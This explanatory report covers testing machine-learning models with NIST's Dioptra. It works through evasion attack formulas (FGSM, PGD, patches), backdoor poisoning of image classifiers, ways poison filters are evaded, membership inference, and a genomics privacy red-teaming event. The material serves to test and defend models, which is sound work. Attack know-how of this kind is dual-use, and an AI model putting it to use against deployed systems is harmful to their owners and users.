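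Putting training and attacks in separate entrypoints can save a lot of training. In the grid of 1,440 runs, suppose one defence retrains the model and two others only clean up the pictures before they reach the model. The researcher then needs an ordinary and a retrained version of each of the 3 models, for 2 datasets and 3 seeds, which makes 36 trained models. If training and the attack share an entrypoint, every job trains its own model, 1,440 in all. With separate entrypoints, 36 jobs train and save the models, and the 1,440 attack jobs load them. At an hour per model, this saves 1,404 hours of training, but she has to keep track of 36 similar files and give each job the right one.

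She should record the scores as metrics. The tutorials print their results in each job's log, which works for two jobs, but 1,440 logs are too many to compare by eye. A metric is a named number, such as the accuracy after each round of training. NIST's *Logging Metrics* explains how the code can record one through the Python client while a job runs. A single request to NIST's REST API then returns the latest metrics for every job in an experiment. A metric holds only one number, so a table showing which signs the model mistakes for which others has to be an artifact.

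### What type checking catches and what it misses

Before a job runs, Dioptra can check that each task will receive the kind of input it expects. In the example from NIST's *Entrypoints*, a user passes a string of text to a task that needs a DataFrame, a common Python format for tables, and Dioptra flags the mismatch. Without the check, the user might not discover the error until the job crashed at that step, perhaps after hours of training.

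The check is only as precise as the types. NIST's *Plugin Parameter Types* explains how to describe a list of whole numbers or an input that may be either text or a number. But a type such as `NumpyArray` is just a name and doesn't describe what the array contains. If pictures and labels are both of type `NumpyArray`, a tester can swap them and the graph will still pass. An input of the built-in type `any` accepts everything, so using it throughout to get rid of error messages in effect turns the check off.

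Dioptra's check relies on what the author has declared, not on the values a task actually produces. NIST's *Declarative Experiment Description* calls the check "not sufficient for correctness".

An experiment can pass Dioptra's type check and still contain a mistake, as one of NIST's own tutorials shows. In *Building a Multi-Step Workflow*, the first task draws 1,000 random numbers with a mean of −5 and a variance of 10, and a later task adds random noise with the same variance. Both tasks use seed 0, so the generator produces the same sequence twice, and the noise added to each number is exactly that number's difference from −5. In the tutorial's log, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, doubles from 3.09 to 6.18. Independent noise would have raised it to about 4.4. The graph passes the check because its types are all correct. The mistake is harmless in a tutorial, but in a real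 test it would mean that the noise wasn't random.

A wrongly implemented attack can pass in the same way. Some programs store pixel brightness as a number from 0 to 255, others from 0 to 1. A change of 8 on the first scale is about 0.03 on the second. If the tester sets the strength to 0.03 but her pictures use the first scale, the attack will barely alter them and the model will seem almost invulnerable. Dioptra accepts both 0.03 and 8 as valid values. She can catch this mistake by running one extra job at an extremely high strength. If the accuracy hardly falls, the attack code is probably broken.

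Test data that has leaked into the training set makes a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test pictures were also in the training set, and the model classifies all of those correctly but only 80% of the rest. It will score 84%, although its accuracy on new pictures is 80%. Types can prevent some leaks. If the tester registers `TrainingImages` and `TestImages` as separate types, even though both are NumPy arrays, Dioptra will block test images from being passed to the training task. It won't detect a picture that is in both sets. For that, the tester needs a task that compares the sets and stops the job if it finds duplicates.

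Dioptra also assumes that a task never alters its inputs, and NIST acknowledges that it can't enforce this in ordinary Python. For example, an attack function might draw stickers directly onto the test pictures instead of onto copies, while another step is meant to score the model on the same pictures without stickers. Neither step depends on the other, so Dioptra may run them in either order. If the attack runs first, the other step will score the model on the stickered pictures, and the attack will seem to have done no damage.

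## Measuring evasion attacks on an image classifier

NIST first designed Dioptra to test image classifiers, and one of the simplest such tests uses handwritten digits. Suppose a bank lets customers deposit a cheque by uploading a photograph of it. The bank's software crops each digit of the amount, and a classifier reads it. The bank wants to know how many digits the classifier would misread if a customer tampered with the photograph.

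### The threat model

Before testing, the bank needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, what he knows and how much he can change. A fraudster who wants the classifier to read a 1 as a 9 needs a targeted attack, which succeeds only if it produces that digit. The test below is untargeted and counts any wrong digit as a success. This is easier to achieve, so the result will overstate how often a fraudster could raise the amount on his cheque.

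The bank has the model's parameters, so it assumes white-box access, which is usually the harder test.

The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker make every pixel lighter or darker by up to 0.1. This is an L∞ limit. An L2 limit instead caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change many pixels slightly or a few drastically. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 has an L2 size of 2.8, and an attacker with that L2 budget could instead turn seven black pixels white.

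The choice of limit can change which model ranks as most robust. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) compares digit classifiers trained with different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters, and scores each classifier by the area under its accuracy curve. Under an L∞ limit, the model trained with RMSprop scored highest at 0.33, while the one trained with plain gradient descent scored 0.22. Under an L2 limit, plain gradient descent ranked first with 0.49, and RMSprop tied for last with 0.41.

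A per-pixel budget suits the bank because the customer controls the file. RAND, a US research organisation, points out that attackers are unlikely to get noise directly into a remote sensor, so the budget is a poor fit for the delivery robot. At the June 2026 webinar, NIST advised testers to ask where and when they can control the environment. Its slides listed a security checkpoint as an example of a controlled environment, and automated driving and image forensics as open ones.

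### The fast gradient sign method

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. During training, a program calculates how the loss would change with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker can keep the parameters fixed and calculate how the loss would change with each pixel. These rates of change, one per pixel, form the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

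Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the gradient. The sign function replaces each non-zero slope in the gradient with +1 or −1, so the corresponding pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

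The formula follows from a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope near the original picture. Write η for the change to the picture and g for the gradient. For a small change,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while keeping each η between −ε and +ε. The limit on one pixel doesn't depend on what he does to the others, so he can maximise each term separately. If a pixel's slope is positive, his best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, −ε. Either way the term equals ε times the size of the slope, and the loss rises by about

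ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

A linear model with three pixels is small enough to attack by hand. Its weights are 2, −1 and 3, and it reads a picture as a "1" if the weighted sum is positive and as a "7" if it is negative. With pixels of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is

2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.6,

so the model correctly reads a "1". The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker moves each pixel against the sign of its weight. With a budget of 0.15, the pixels become 0.15, 0.75 and 0.05, and the score becomes

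2 × 0.15 − 1 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.05 = −0.3.

The score falls by 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.9, and the label changes to "7". A budget of 0.1 would have brought the score to zero. That threshold is the picture's robustness radius, one of the metrics on NIST's webinar slides.

Suppose a linear model has 784 weights, one per pixel, all of equal size w. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each pixel by ε in whichever direction moves the score the way the attacker wants, so the score changes by 784 × ε × w. If each pixel is instead made lighter or darker by ε at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically changes by only √784 × ε × w, or 28 × ε × w. FGSM therefore changes the score 28 times as much as random noise of the same strength. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so the attacker has a larger advantage on real pictures, which have many more pixels.

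Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation, while proposing another. Later measurements counted against the linear explanation. Many neural networks consist of a huge number of flat pieces joined at edges, and if the linear explanation is right, an image and its attacked version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that a network bends more in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM still fools many models, but because it takes one long step in a fixed direction, it may miss a better attack nearby when the surface bends.

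### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single long step with many short ones and recalculates the gradient after each. In the version in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), the attack starts from a random point close to the original picture and then repeats

xᵏ⁺¹ = Proj(xᵏ + δ · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵏ, y))),

where xᵏ is the picture after k steps and δ is the step size. "Proj" stands for projection. If a step takes a pixel outside the budget, or outside the range from black to white, the program puts it back on the nearest permitted value.

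With a budget of 0.15, a pixel with a brightness of 0.50 has to stay between 0.35 and 0.65. If the random start is 0.52, the step size is 0.1 and the gradient is positive, the first step takes the pixel to 0.62. The second would take it to 0.72, so the projection brings it back to 0.65. By then the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient for this one may have turned negative. If so, the third step lowers it to 0.55. FGSM would have moved the pixel from 0.50 to 0.65 in its single step.

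The tester has to choose the number and size of the steps as well as the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made PGD a standard test, used 40 steps of 0.01 for handwritten digits. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it used 7 steps of 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. Those seven steps can move a pixel by up to 14, which is more than enough to reach the budget.

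It is easy to set a budget that an attack can't reach. In one training run in HEART's tutorial *How to Create Defenses*, the attack has a budget of 0.3 but takes only 10 steps of 0.01, so it can't change any pixel by more than 0.1, a third of the stated budget. A tester should multiply the number of steps by the step size before trusting a reported budget.

A 40-step PGD attack takes about 40 times as long as FGSM. FGSM is good for checking that the workflow runs, but the tester should report the PGD score, because FGSM is a weaker attack and can make a model look more robust than it is.

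### Adversarial patches

A patch attack changes only a small part of the picture but can change that part completely. Brown and colleagues introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They designed a sticker to make a classifier output "toaster". When they put the sticker on a table, the classifier labelled a photograph of the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence.

FGSM and PGD make a separate pattern for each picture, whereas one patch works on many scenes that its designer has never seen. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, writes the search for a patch p as

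arg max over p of the average of L(A(p, x, t, l), y).

A is the operation that pastes the patch onto picture x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation. L measures how well the attack works, and the average runs over many pictures, locations and transformations. In practice, a program pastes the patch at a random location, calculates the gradient for the patch's pixels, adjusts them and repeats. HEART's tutorial uses a 50-by-50-pixel patch on 224-by-224-pixel pictures, keeps the patch in one place and adjusts it 1,000 times.

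That patch covers 5% of the picture. A patch attack is limited by the patch's area, so the robot's testers would measure accuracy at several sticker sizes, as the bank does at several values of ε. They should also print some of the stickers and photograph them on real signs, since a printer may not reproduce the colours and the camera will capture them at an angle.

### The test as Dioptra tasks

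The bank's tester needs five tasks, which she can divide between two entrypoints. In *Workflow Architecture*, NIST similarly separates training a model from creating the attacked pictures.

| Entrypoint | Task | What it takes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Load data | A folder of digits | Pictures and correct labels |
| Training | Train | Training pictures and labels | A model, saved as an artifact |
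| Attack | Attack | The saved model, test pictures, labels and ε | Attacked pictures, saved as an artifact |
| Attack | Predict | The saved model and the attacked pictures | Predicted labels |
| Attack | Score | Predicted and correct labels | Robust accuracy, saved as a metric |

Once these are in a task graph, she runs one training job and then one attack job for each budget. The attack task needs the correct labels because the loss depends on them. She should include a job with ε = 0, whose score should equal the model's clean accuracy. If it doesn't, the workflow has an error.

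The tester also has to apply the attack's perturbation budget on the right scale. Many programs normalise pictures before passing them to the model, by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. For MNIST, the usual set of handwritten digits, the standard deviation is 0.3081, so a change of 0.3 to the normalised picture changes the original brightness by only 0.3 × 0.3081, or about 0.09.

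The PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) handles this correctly. Its code converts each picture back to the 0-to-1 scale, adds the change, clips values to that range and normalises the result again.

### The accuracy curve

In a PyTorch tutorial, Inkawhich ran FGSM against a small neural network on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The figures below come from that tutorial, not from Dioptra, but the five tasks would produce the same kind of table.

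| Budget ε | Correct out of 10,000 | Accuracy | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,873 | 98.73% | – |
| 0.05 | 9,630 | 96.30% | 2.43 points |
| 0.10 | 9,059 | 90.59% | 5.71 points |
| 0.15 | 7,793 | 77.93% | 12.66 points |
| 0.20 | 5,579 | 55.79% | 22.14 points |
| 0.25 | 3,254 | 32.54% | 23.25 points |
| 0.30 | 1,654 | 16.54% | 16.00 points |

Accuracy barely falls at first as the budget ε increases. It drops faster from about 0.1, fastest between 0.2 and 0.25, and then more slowly. It crosses 50% at a budget of about 0.21. The tutorial's text describes a slightly different curve, which falls to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, before ε reaches 0.3. The text probably dates from an earlier run, and the printed counts are the better guide.

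A robust accuracy figure can't be interpreted without its attack budget, since the same model is 91% accurate under attack at a budget of 0.1 and 17% accurate at 0.3. Accuracy also depends on the attack and the model. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that a different type of network misclassified 89.4% of digits under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, which leaves about 11% correct, while Inkawhich's network got 33% right at that budget.

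The bank can decide which part of the curve matters by looking at the attacked pictures. Inkawhich found that the changes start to show at a budget of 0.15 and are obvious at 0.3, although a person can still read the digits. If a clerk glances at every cheque, the bank might care most about budgets up to 0.1. If errors are independent, a per-digit accuracy of 90.59% in that range means the model reads all four digits of an amount correctly only 67% of the time, compared with 95% without an attack.

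Testers also divide by different totals. Inkawhich's code doesn't attack pictures that the model already gets wrong, but it counts them as errors and divides by all 10,000. At a budget of 0.2, the attack succeeded on 4,294 of the 9,873 pictures it tried, an attack success rate of 43.5%. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* reserves "robust" performance for a score on all the pictures and "adversarial" performance for a score on those that the model got right before the attack. Here the two scores are 55.8% and 56.5%, but a model that got 60% right before the attack and 30% after it would have a robust accuracy of 30% and an "adversarial" accuracy of 50%. The webinar slides list "adversarial accuracy" without defining it, so anyone who uses the term should give the formula.

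### Sampling error

The 10,000 test digits are a sample of all the digits that people might write, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n pictures is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

Near 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point either way with 10,000 pictures, 3 points with 1,000 and 10 points with 100. Inkawhich's 55.79% therefore represents a range of about 54.8% to 56.8%. The margin shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, and is only 0.2 points for the clean accuracy of 98.73%. Halving the margin requires four times as many pictures.

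A slow attack can tempt her to use only 100 pictures. That is enough to distinguish 90% from 50%, but not 55% from 50%.

A tester comparing two models can detect smaller differences with the same number of pictures if she attacks the same pictures for both. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, model A gets 520 right under attack and model B gets 490. If she had used a separate set of pictures for each model, the margin of error on the 3-point difference would be 4.4 points, and she could not tell which model was better. With a shared set, she can count the pictures on which the models disagree. If only A is right on 40 pictures and only B is right on 10, the margin falls to 1.4 points, well below A's 3-point lead. She needs each model's individual predictions to count the disagreements, so it helps to save them along with the totals.

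### Two defences and their cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. For each batch of training pictures, the program attacks the current model and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. As a formula, the training looks for the parameters θ that

minimise the average of [the maximum over η of J(θ, x + η, y)],

with every pixel's change within the budget. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training does the rest. With a 7-step attack, each training picture takes about eight forward-and-backward passes instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as long.

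Adversarial training can make a classifier much more resistant to evasion attacks. In *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods*, adversarially trained digit classifiers kept between 83.5% and 91.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, depending on the optimiser. Inkawhich's undefended network kept 16.54% at the same budget. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the gap is far too wide to be sampling error.

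The defence lowers clean accuracy more on harder pictures. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it raised the larger CIFAR10 network's accuracy under a PGD attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The trade-off was much worse in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) for a small CIFAR10 network whose training set included 50 attacked pictures. Its clean accuracy fell by 7.27 points to 75.54%, while its accuracy under two attacks rose by only 1.48 and 2.50 points, to about a third.

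In slides from 2025, Vassilev of NIST said it is impossible to maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time, and told organisations to set priorities according to the use. The defence raised the larger CIFAR10 network's accuracy by 42.3 points on attacked pictures and lowered it by 7.9 points on clean ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence is worthwhile only when attackers have tampered with more than about 16% of the pictures. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 2%. The bank can probably estimate both the share of tampered pictures and the relative harm of errors from its fraud records.

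Input preprocessing cleans up each image before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. NIST's webinar slides give the example of spatial smoothing, which blurs each pixel with its neighbours. Another method is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and may remove the attacker's noise with it. Preprocessing takes little computation and works on models that the user can't retrain. But it also discards detail that the model needs, and the user has to choose how much to remove. HEART's tutorial warns that a JPEG quality of 95 may remove too little of the attack, while a quality of 1 can reduce accuracy on clean images.

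The tutorial tries both defences on a model that recognises buildings, ships and other objects in overhead images. It uses only 12 images:

| Defence | Correct on clean images | Correct on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Adversarial training, scored on the old attacked images | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Adversarial training, scored on newly attacked images | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
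| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

With only 12 test images, a score of four correct is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 10% to 65%, so the table can't show which defence is better. The tutorial also doesn't test adversarial training fairly, because it trains the model on the same 12 images it uses for testing.

After adversarial training, the model seemed to have improved from 4 correct images to 7, but the program had made those attacked images before the retraining, using the old model's gradients. When it made new ones against the retrained model, the score fell back to 4. In Dioptra, the tester should therefore give the attack task the defended model as its input and not reuse an artifact from an earlier job. The JPEG result has the same weakness because the attack did not account for the compression. Only an adaptive attack would show how much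 of the gain is real.

She should also measure clean accuracy separately for each defence. HEART's next example cleans the images by a different method but gives the same clean accuracy as for JPEG compression, 7 out of 12, because the code reused the clean predictions from the JPEG test.

### NIST's own demonstrations

The NIST team has presented this kind of test for years. In 2021, at the RSA Conference, a large annual security event, Rowe and Tabassi explained in *Making Sense of the Landscape of Attacks and Defenses Against AI* how the NCCoE's lab could help relate attacks to defences. In their abstract, they promised "useful metrics for trustworthiness" but gave no figures. The lab presented a session on metrics at the 2022 conference. On 13 July 2022, Booth presented *Artificial Intelligence Security Metrics and Threats* to NIST's advisory board.

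The live evasion demonstration on 9 June 2026 is the most recent. Its slides list parts of the digit test, including MNIST, the fast gradient method, adversarial training and clean accuracy, but give no accuracy results. They also show single pictures with the classifier's confidence. One example of a perturbation attack has the labels "sports car" at 75% and "purse" at 41%, presumably for the same picture before and after the attack. Such a pair shows that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

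The slides therefore have no score for a new user to check her installation against, but she can use Inkawhich's results. The tutorial provides the trained model for download, and FGSM involves no random choices. If she runs that model and code as Dioptra tasks on the same 10,000 digits, she should get almost exactly the same seven counts. If any count differs by more than a few pictures, that would point to a mistake in her tasks, most likely in the scale of the budget.

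## Measuring poisoning and privacy attacks

An evasion test can use the same trained model for every attack and every budget. A poisoning attack happens before the model exists, so the tester has to train a new model for each condition. A privacy test can reuse a trained model, but the tester needs some records that she knows were in the training set and some that she knows were not.

Poisoning tests can require a lot of retraining. Suppose the bank wants to test the effect of a fraudster tampering with its digit classifier's training pictures. It tries four poison rates (the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added), three kinds of tampering and five seeds, so it must train 60 poisoned models, plus five ordinary ones for comparison. At an hour per model, training takes 65 hours. An evasion test with five seeds would need only the five ordinary models.

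For a poisoning attack in Dioptra, the attack task moves to the training entrypoint, between loading the data and training. The slides from NIST NCCoE's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) list one poisoning attack, Poison Frogs, in the same group as adversarial training, since both change the training images. The tester can make the poison rate a parameter and set it to zero for the ordinary models. She should also save the list of altered images as an artifact, because scoring a defence requires it.

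She should also split the data into training and test sets before she poisons any of it. Otherwise, some test pictures will carry the attacker's false labels, and the model will be scored as correct when it repeats them.

### Lower accuracy or a hidden trigger

Some poisoning attacks are meant to make a model useless. In an early example that NIST (2025) describes, researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on them began to block real messages. A simpler method is to flip labels, for instance marking 3s as 8s, though the attacker may have to alter a large share of the training set. The tester can measure this kind of attack using only the model's accuracy on clean test data, because the damage affects all inputs.

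Targeted poisoning, such as the Poison Frogs attack, changes the model's answer for a few inputs that the attacker has chosen in advance. Such attacks take a lot of computation to measure, because each poisoned model gives only one success or failure per chosen input. A tester who wants the success rate to within 10 percentage points needs about 100 attempts, which means training the model 100 times if each attempt has its own poisoned data.

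A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen label whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) explains that the model performs normally without the trigger. The trigger may look like the sticker in a patch attack, but a program must design that sticker to exploit weaknesses the model already has. The attacker can choose almost any pattern as a backdoor trigger, because the model learns to link it to the chosen label during training.

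In 2017, Gu and colleagues created BadNets, the earliest known backdoor in an image classifier. They added a small pattern to some of the training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. In one version, the classifier read handwritten digits correctly unless the pattern was present, in which case it added 1 to the answer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (2021), Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues did the same with a printable pattern. Their model recognised people and objects normally, but labelled a person with a bull's-eye as a teddy bear. The bull's-eye had no effect next to any other object.

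Attackers need some influence over the training data, which makes poisoning hard to carry out. The real cases NIST lists involved models that kept learning from the public, such as Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Microsoft took down in 2016 after less than a day. The bank would run a similar risk if it retrained its classifier on customers' cheques. A fraudster could upload cheques with a small pen mark beside some digits, but he couldn't choose the labels if clerks typed them in. He would have to mark genuine 9s and hope the classifier learned to associate the mark with a 9. Such "clean-label" attacks usually need more poisoned examples, so a test that lets the attacker choose the labels would exaggerate the bank's risk.

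### Measuring a backdoor

A backdoor test needs both clean accuracy and the attack success rate. Suppose the bank has 60,000 training pictures. Its tester picks 600 that aren't 9s, draws a small white square in the corner of each and changes the label to 9, so the poison rate is 1%. She trains one model on this set and another on the original pictures. Then she tests both on 10,000 untouched pictures, of which 1,000 are 9s, and on copies of the other 9,000 with the square added. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

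| Test | Ordinary model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched pictures it reads correctly | 9,870 of 10,000 (98.7%) | 9,860 of 10,000 (98.6%) |
| Pictures with the square that it reads as 9 | 18 of 9,000 (0.2%) | 8,910 of 9,000 (99%) |

Clean accuracy fell by less than the margin of error, which is about 0.2 points for this many pictures. A bank that checked only clean accuracy would accept the poisoned model, and a fraudster who knew about the square could make the model read nearly any digit as a 9.

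The tester leaves out the real 9s because reading them as 9s is correct and doesn't show that the backdoor worked. If she included them, a backdoor that never worked would still have a success rate of about 10%. The ordinary model's score on the altered pictures matters too. If it also read most of them as 9s, the square would be causing the errors by covering part of the digit, and the poisoning would explain little of the attack's success.

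She can now lower the poison rate until the backdoor stops working, to find how many of the bank's training pictures a fraudster would have to poison. *Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, has code for this kind of backdoor on similar digits, and she could adapt that code into Dioptra tasks.

A buyer, who has neither the trigger nor the training data, needs a program that examines the finished model. NIST has published sets of models for testing such programs. One set in the *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020) contains 1,000 image classifiers with three architectures. NIST trained them on computer-generated pictures of invented traffic signs pasted onto road scenes, and poisoned exactly half of them with a trigger. Since NIST knows which half, it can count how many poisoned models a detection program detects and how many clean ones the program wrongly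 flags.

A good score on such a set can still mislead a buyer. Suppose a program flags 90% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones. In NIST's set, it would flag 450 poisoned models and 50 clean ones, so nine out of ten flags would be correct. If only 1% of the models on the market had backdoors, it would flag 9 poisoned models and 99 clean ones in every thousand, and more than nine out of ten flags would be wrong.

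### Filtering the training data

The most direct defence is to find the poisoned examples and remove them before training. One method trains the model with and without each example, and rejects the example if including it lowers accuracy. This suits attacks that lower general accuracy, but it is a poor way to find backdoors, because training on a picture with a trigger has almost no effect on accuracy on clean pictures.

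Filters for backdoors usually examine how a trained network represents each picture internally. A 3 with a white square and the label 9 still has the shape of a 3, so the network may represent it differently from real 9s. The filter groups the pictures that share a label and removes any small, separate cluster. According to NIST, this works better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data. An attacker can poison fewer pictures to avoid detection, but then the backdoor may not work. Some of these filters also failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors.

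A backdoor trigger reliably predicts a label, as does every useful feature in clean data. No filter can tell a trigger from a useful feature without some assumption about the attack, such as that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data.

A tester who has saved the list of altered pictures can count how many the filter finds, but she also has to retrain on the filtered data and measure the attack success rate again. If the filter removes 540 of the bank's 600 poisoned pictures, along with 1,200 clean ones, its detection rate is 90%, but the 60 poisoned pictures that remain, about 0.1% of the set, may be enough for the attack to work. She should also check clean accuracy, especially on unusual handwriting, which a filter can easily mistake for poison.

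### Was this record in the training set?

Membership inference, the insurer's attack on the hospital's model, can cause harm even if the attacker already has the record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set also learns that the neighbour has the disease.

The attack works because models tend to fit their training data more closely than new data. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 99% for an X-ray from its training set and 80% for a similar new one. The loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, is 0.01 for the training X-ray and 0.22 for the new one. The simplest attack classifies a record as part of the training set if its loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on the training data.

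This attack often mistakes easy records for members, because a textbook X-ray has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. A more careful attack, LiRA, trains several substitute models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the real model's output resembles more. This requires a lot of extra training and data similar to the original.

To run a fair test, the tester randomly sets aside some records before training to serve as non-members. If she collects the non-members later, or from another hospital, the attack may succeed by recognising images from a different X-ray machine rather than by detecting which records were used in training.

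Accuracy is the obvious measure, but it can hide a serious leak. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| Attack | Members it flags | Non-members it flags | Accuracy | Share of flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 1 | 51.45% | 97% |
| Loose | 600 | 500 | 55% | 55% |

The cautious attack classifies 30 members and 999 non-members correctly, or 1,029 out of 2,000, which is barely better than guessing. But 30 of the 31 people it flags are members, and those 30 patients have lost their privacy. The loose attack has a higher accuracy, but when it flags someone, it is right only slightly more often than a guess would be. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags). The cautious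 attack has a true-positive rate of 3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The 97% applies only when half the records are members. If an insurer ran the cautious attack on 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 were in the training set, it would flag 30 members and about 99 others, so only 23% of its accusations would be right. Small tests are also unreliable for measuring very low false-alarm rates. One false alarm among 1,000 non-members is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, so a tester needs many thousands of non-members to measure such rates.

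### Reconstruction and model copying

A reconstruction attack tries to recover the contents of training records. Some attacks produce only a typical example of a class, such as an average face for one person's name. Others recover actual records or fill in a missing detail of a record that the attacker partly knows. The tester has to compare the result with what the attacker could have guessed without the model. If 95% of patients don't smoke, an attack that infers smoking status with 95% accuracy does no better than guessing that no patient smokes.

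Model copying needs a comparison of the same kind. An attacker sends many inputs to an online model and trains his own model on the answers. NIST cites work showing that he can't recover the exact original this way, though he may get a model that behaves much like it. Counting how often the two models agree on new inputs is a weak test on easy tasks, because accurate models agree on most inputs even when neither is a copy. For example, two digit classifiers that are each 98.7% accurate on the same pictures must agree on at least 97.4% of them. A more useful test is to count how often evasion attacks designed on the copy also fool the original, since attackers often copy a model to design such attacks.

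### What the noise setting guarantees

The main defence against membership inference and reconstruction is differential privacy. During training, the program limits how much each record can change the model and then adds random noise. A number called ε (the same letter as the perturbation budget, but unrelated to it) describes how strong the protection is, and a lower ε means more noise. For any two training sets that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

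probability of S with the record ≤ e^ε × probability of S without it + δ,

where δ is a tiny allowance, often 0.00001. Let S stand for "the attack flags this record", and the formula limits the attack directly:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 limits the true-positive rate to about 0.27%, and an ε of 5 limits it to about 15%. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the guarantee permits an attack that finds practically every member. A model trained with that setting may still resist real attacks, but this has to be tested. Differential privacy doesn't protect against model copying at any setting, because it protects the training data, not the model.

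### NIST's genomics red-teaming event

In 2025, NIST held a public event to find out how much protection such settings give in practice. The event used NIST's Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Testbeds, which are separate from Dioptra and have their own code. *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Mitchell, 2025) describes four simulated institutions, or clients, that held genetic data and trained models by federated learning. In federated learning, each client trains on its own records and sends only model updates to a central server. The attackers played a dishonest server.

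The organisers used data from soybeans and later dogs to avoid putting anyone's privacy at risk. The soybean models predicted seed coat colour. Teams did not have to submit their attack code. According to *Submit*, NIST's instructions for participants, they sent in their guesses and received an accuracy score, and could practise on one client's membership list.

Genetic data is difficult to protect with noise. Differential privacy works best with many people and few columns, but a hospital may have only 50 to 100 patients with a given condition and millions of genetic variants for each patient. The organisers wanted the models to be at least 70% accurate for all but the smallest client. According to NIST NCCoE, this required an ε of at least 5 for the simplest soybean tasks and at least 20 for the dog data. The 70% refers to accuracy on the training data, which overstates how well a model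 that has memorised that data would perform on new data.

The June 2026 webinar gave these results:

| Attack | Values of ε | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, soybeans | 10, 200, no noise | 80% success for the best attack on the most vulnerable client; similar resistance at all three settings |
| Reconstructing identifying genes, soybeans | 5, 200, no noise | Under 10% accuracy, with some difference between settings |
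| Reconstructing identifying genes, dogs | 20, 200, no noise | Up to 40% accuracy, the same at all three settings |
| Detecting whether an update included a hound | Not stated | About 50%, no better than guessing |

The organisers scored reconstruction on selected genes because most of any genome matches a published reference, which an attacker can copy. About 30 well-chosen genes were enough to identify more than 80% of the individuals. An attacker could also inflate the score by guessing all 0s. The models stored each genetic letter as four digits, one 1 and three 0s, so this guess gets three-quarters of the digits right. When the organisers gave credit for the 0s in the soybean test, accuracy rose to nearly the share of 0s in the data.

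The 40% result on dogs came after the organisers gave the problem separately to MITRE and to the AI model Claude. Both accounted for the four-digit format and reduced the number of columns. One participant in the event had also built a highly successful attack with the standard version of GPT-4o, so people who aren't specialists may be able to mount these attacks too.

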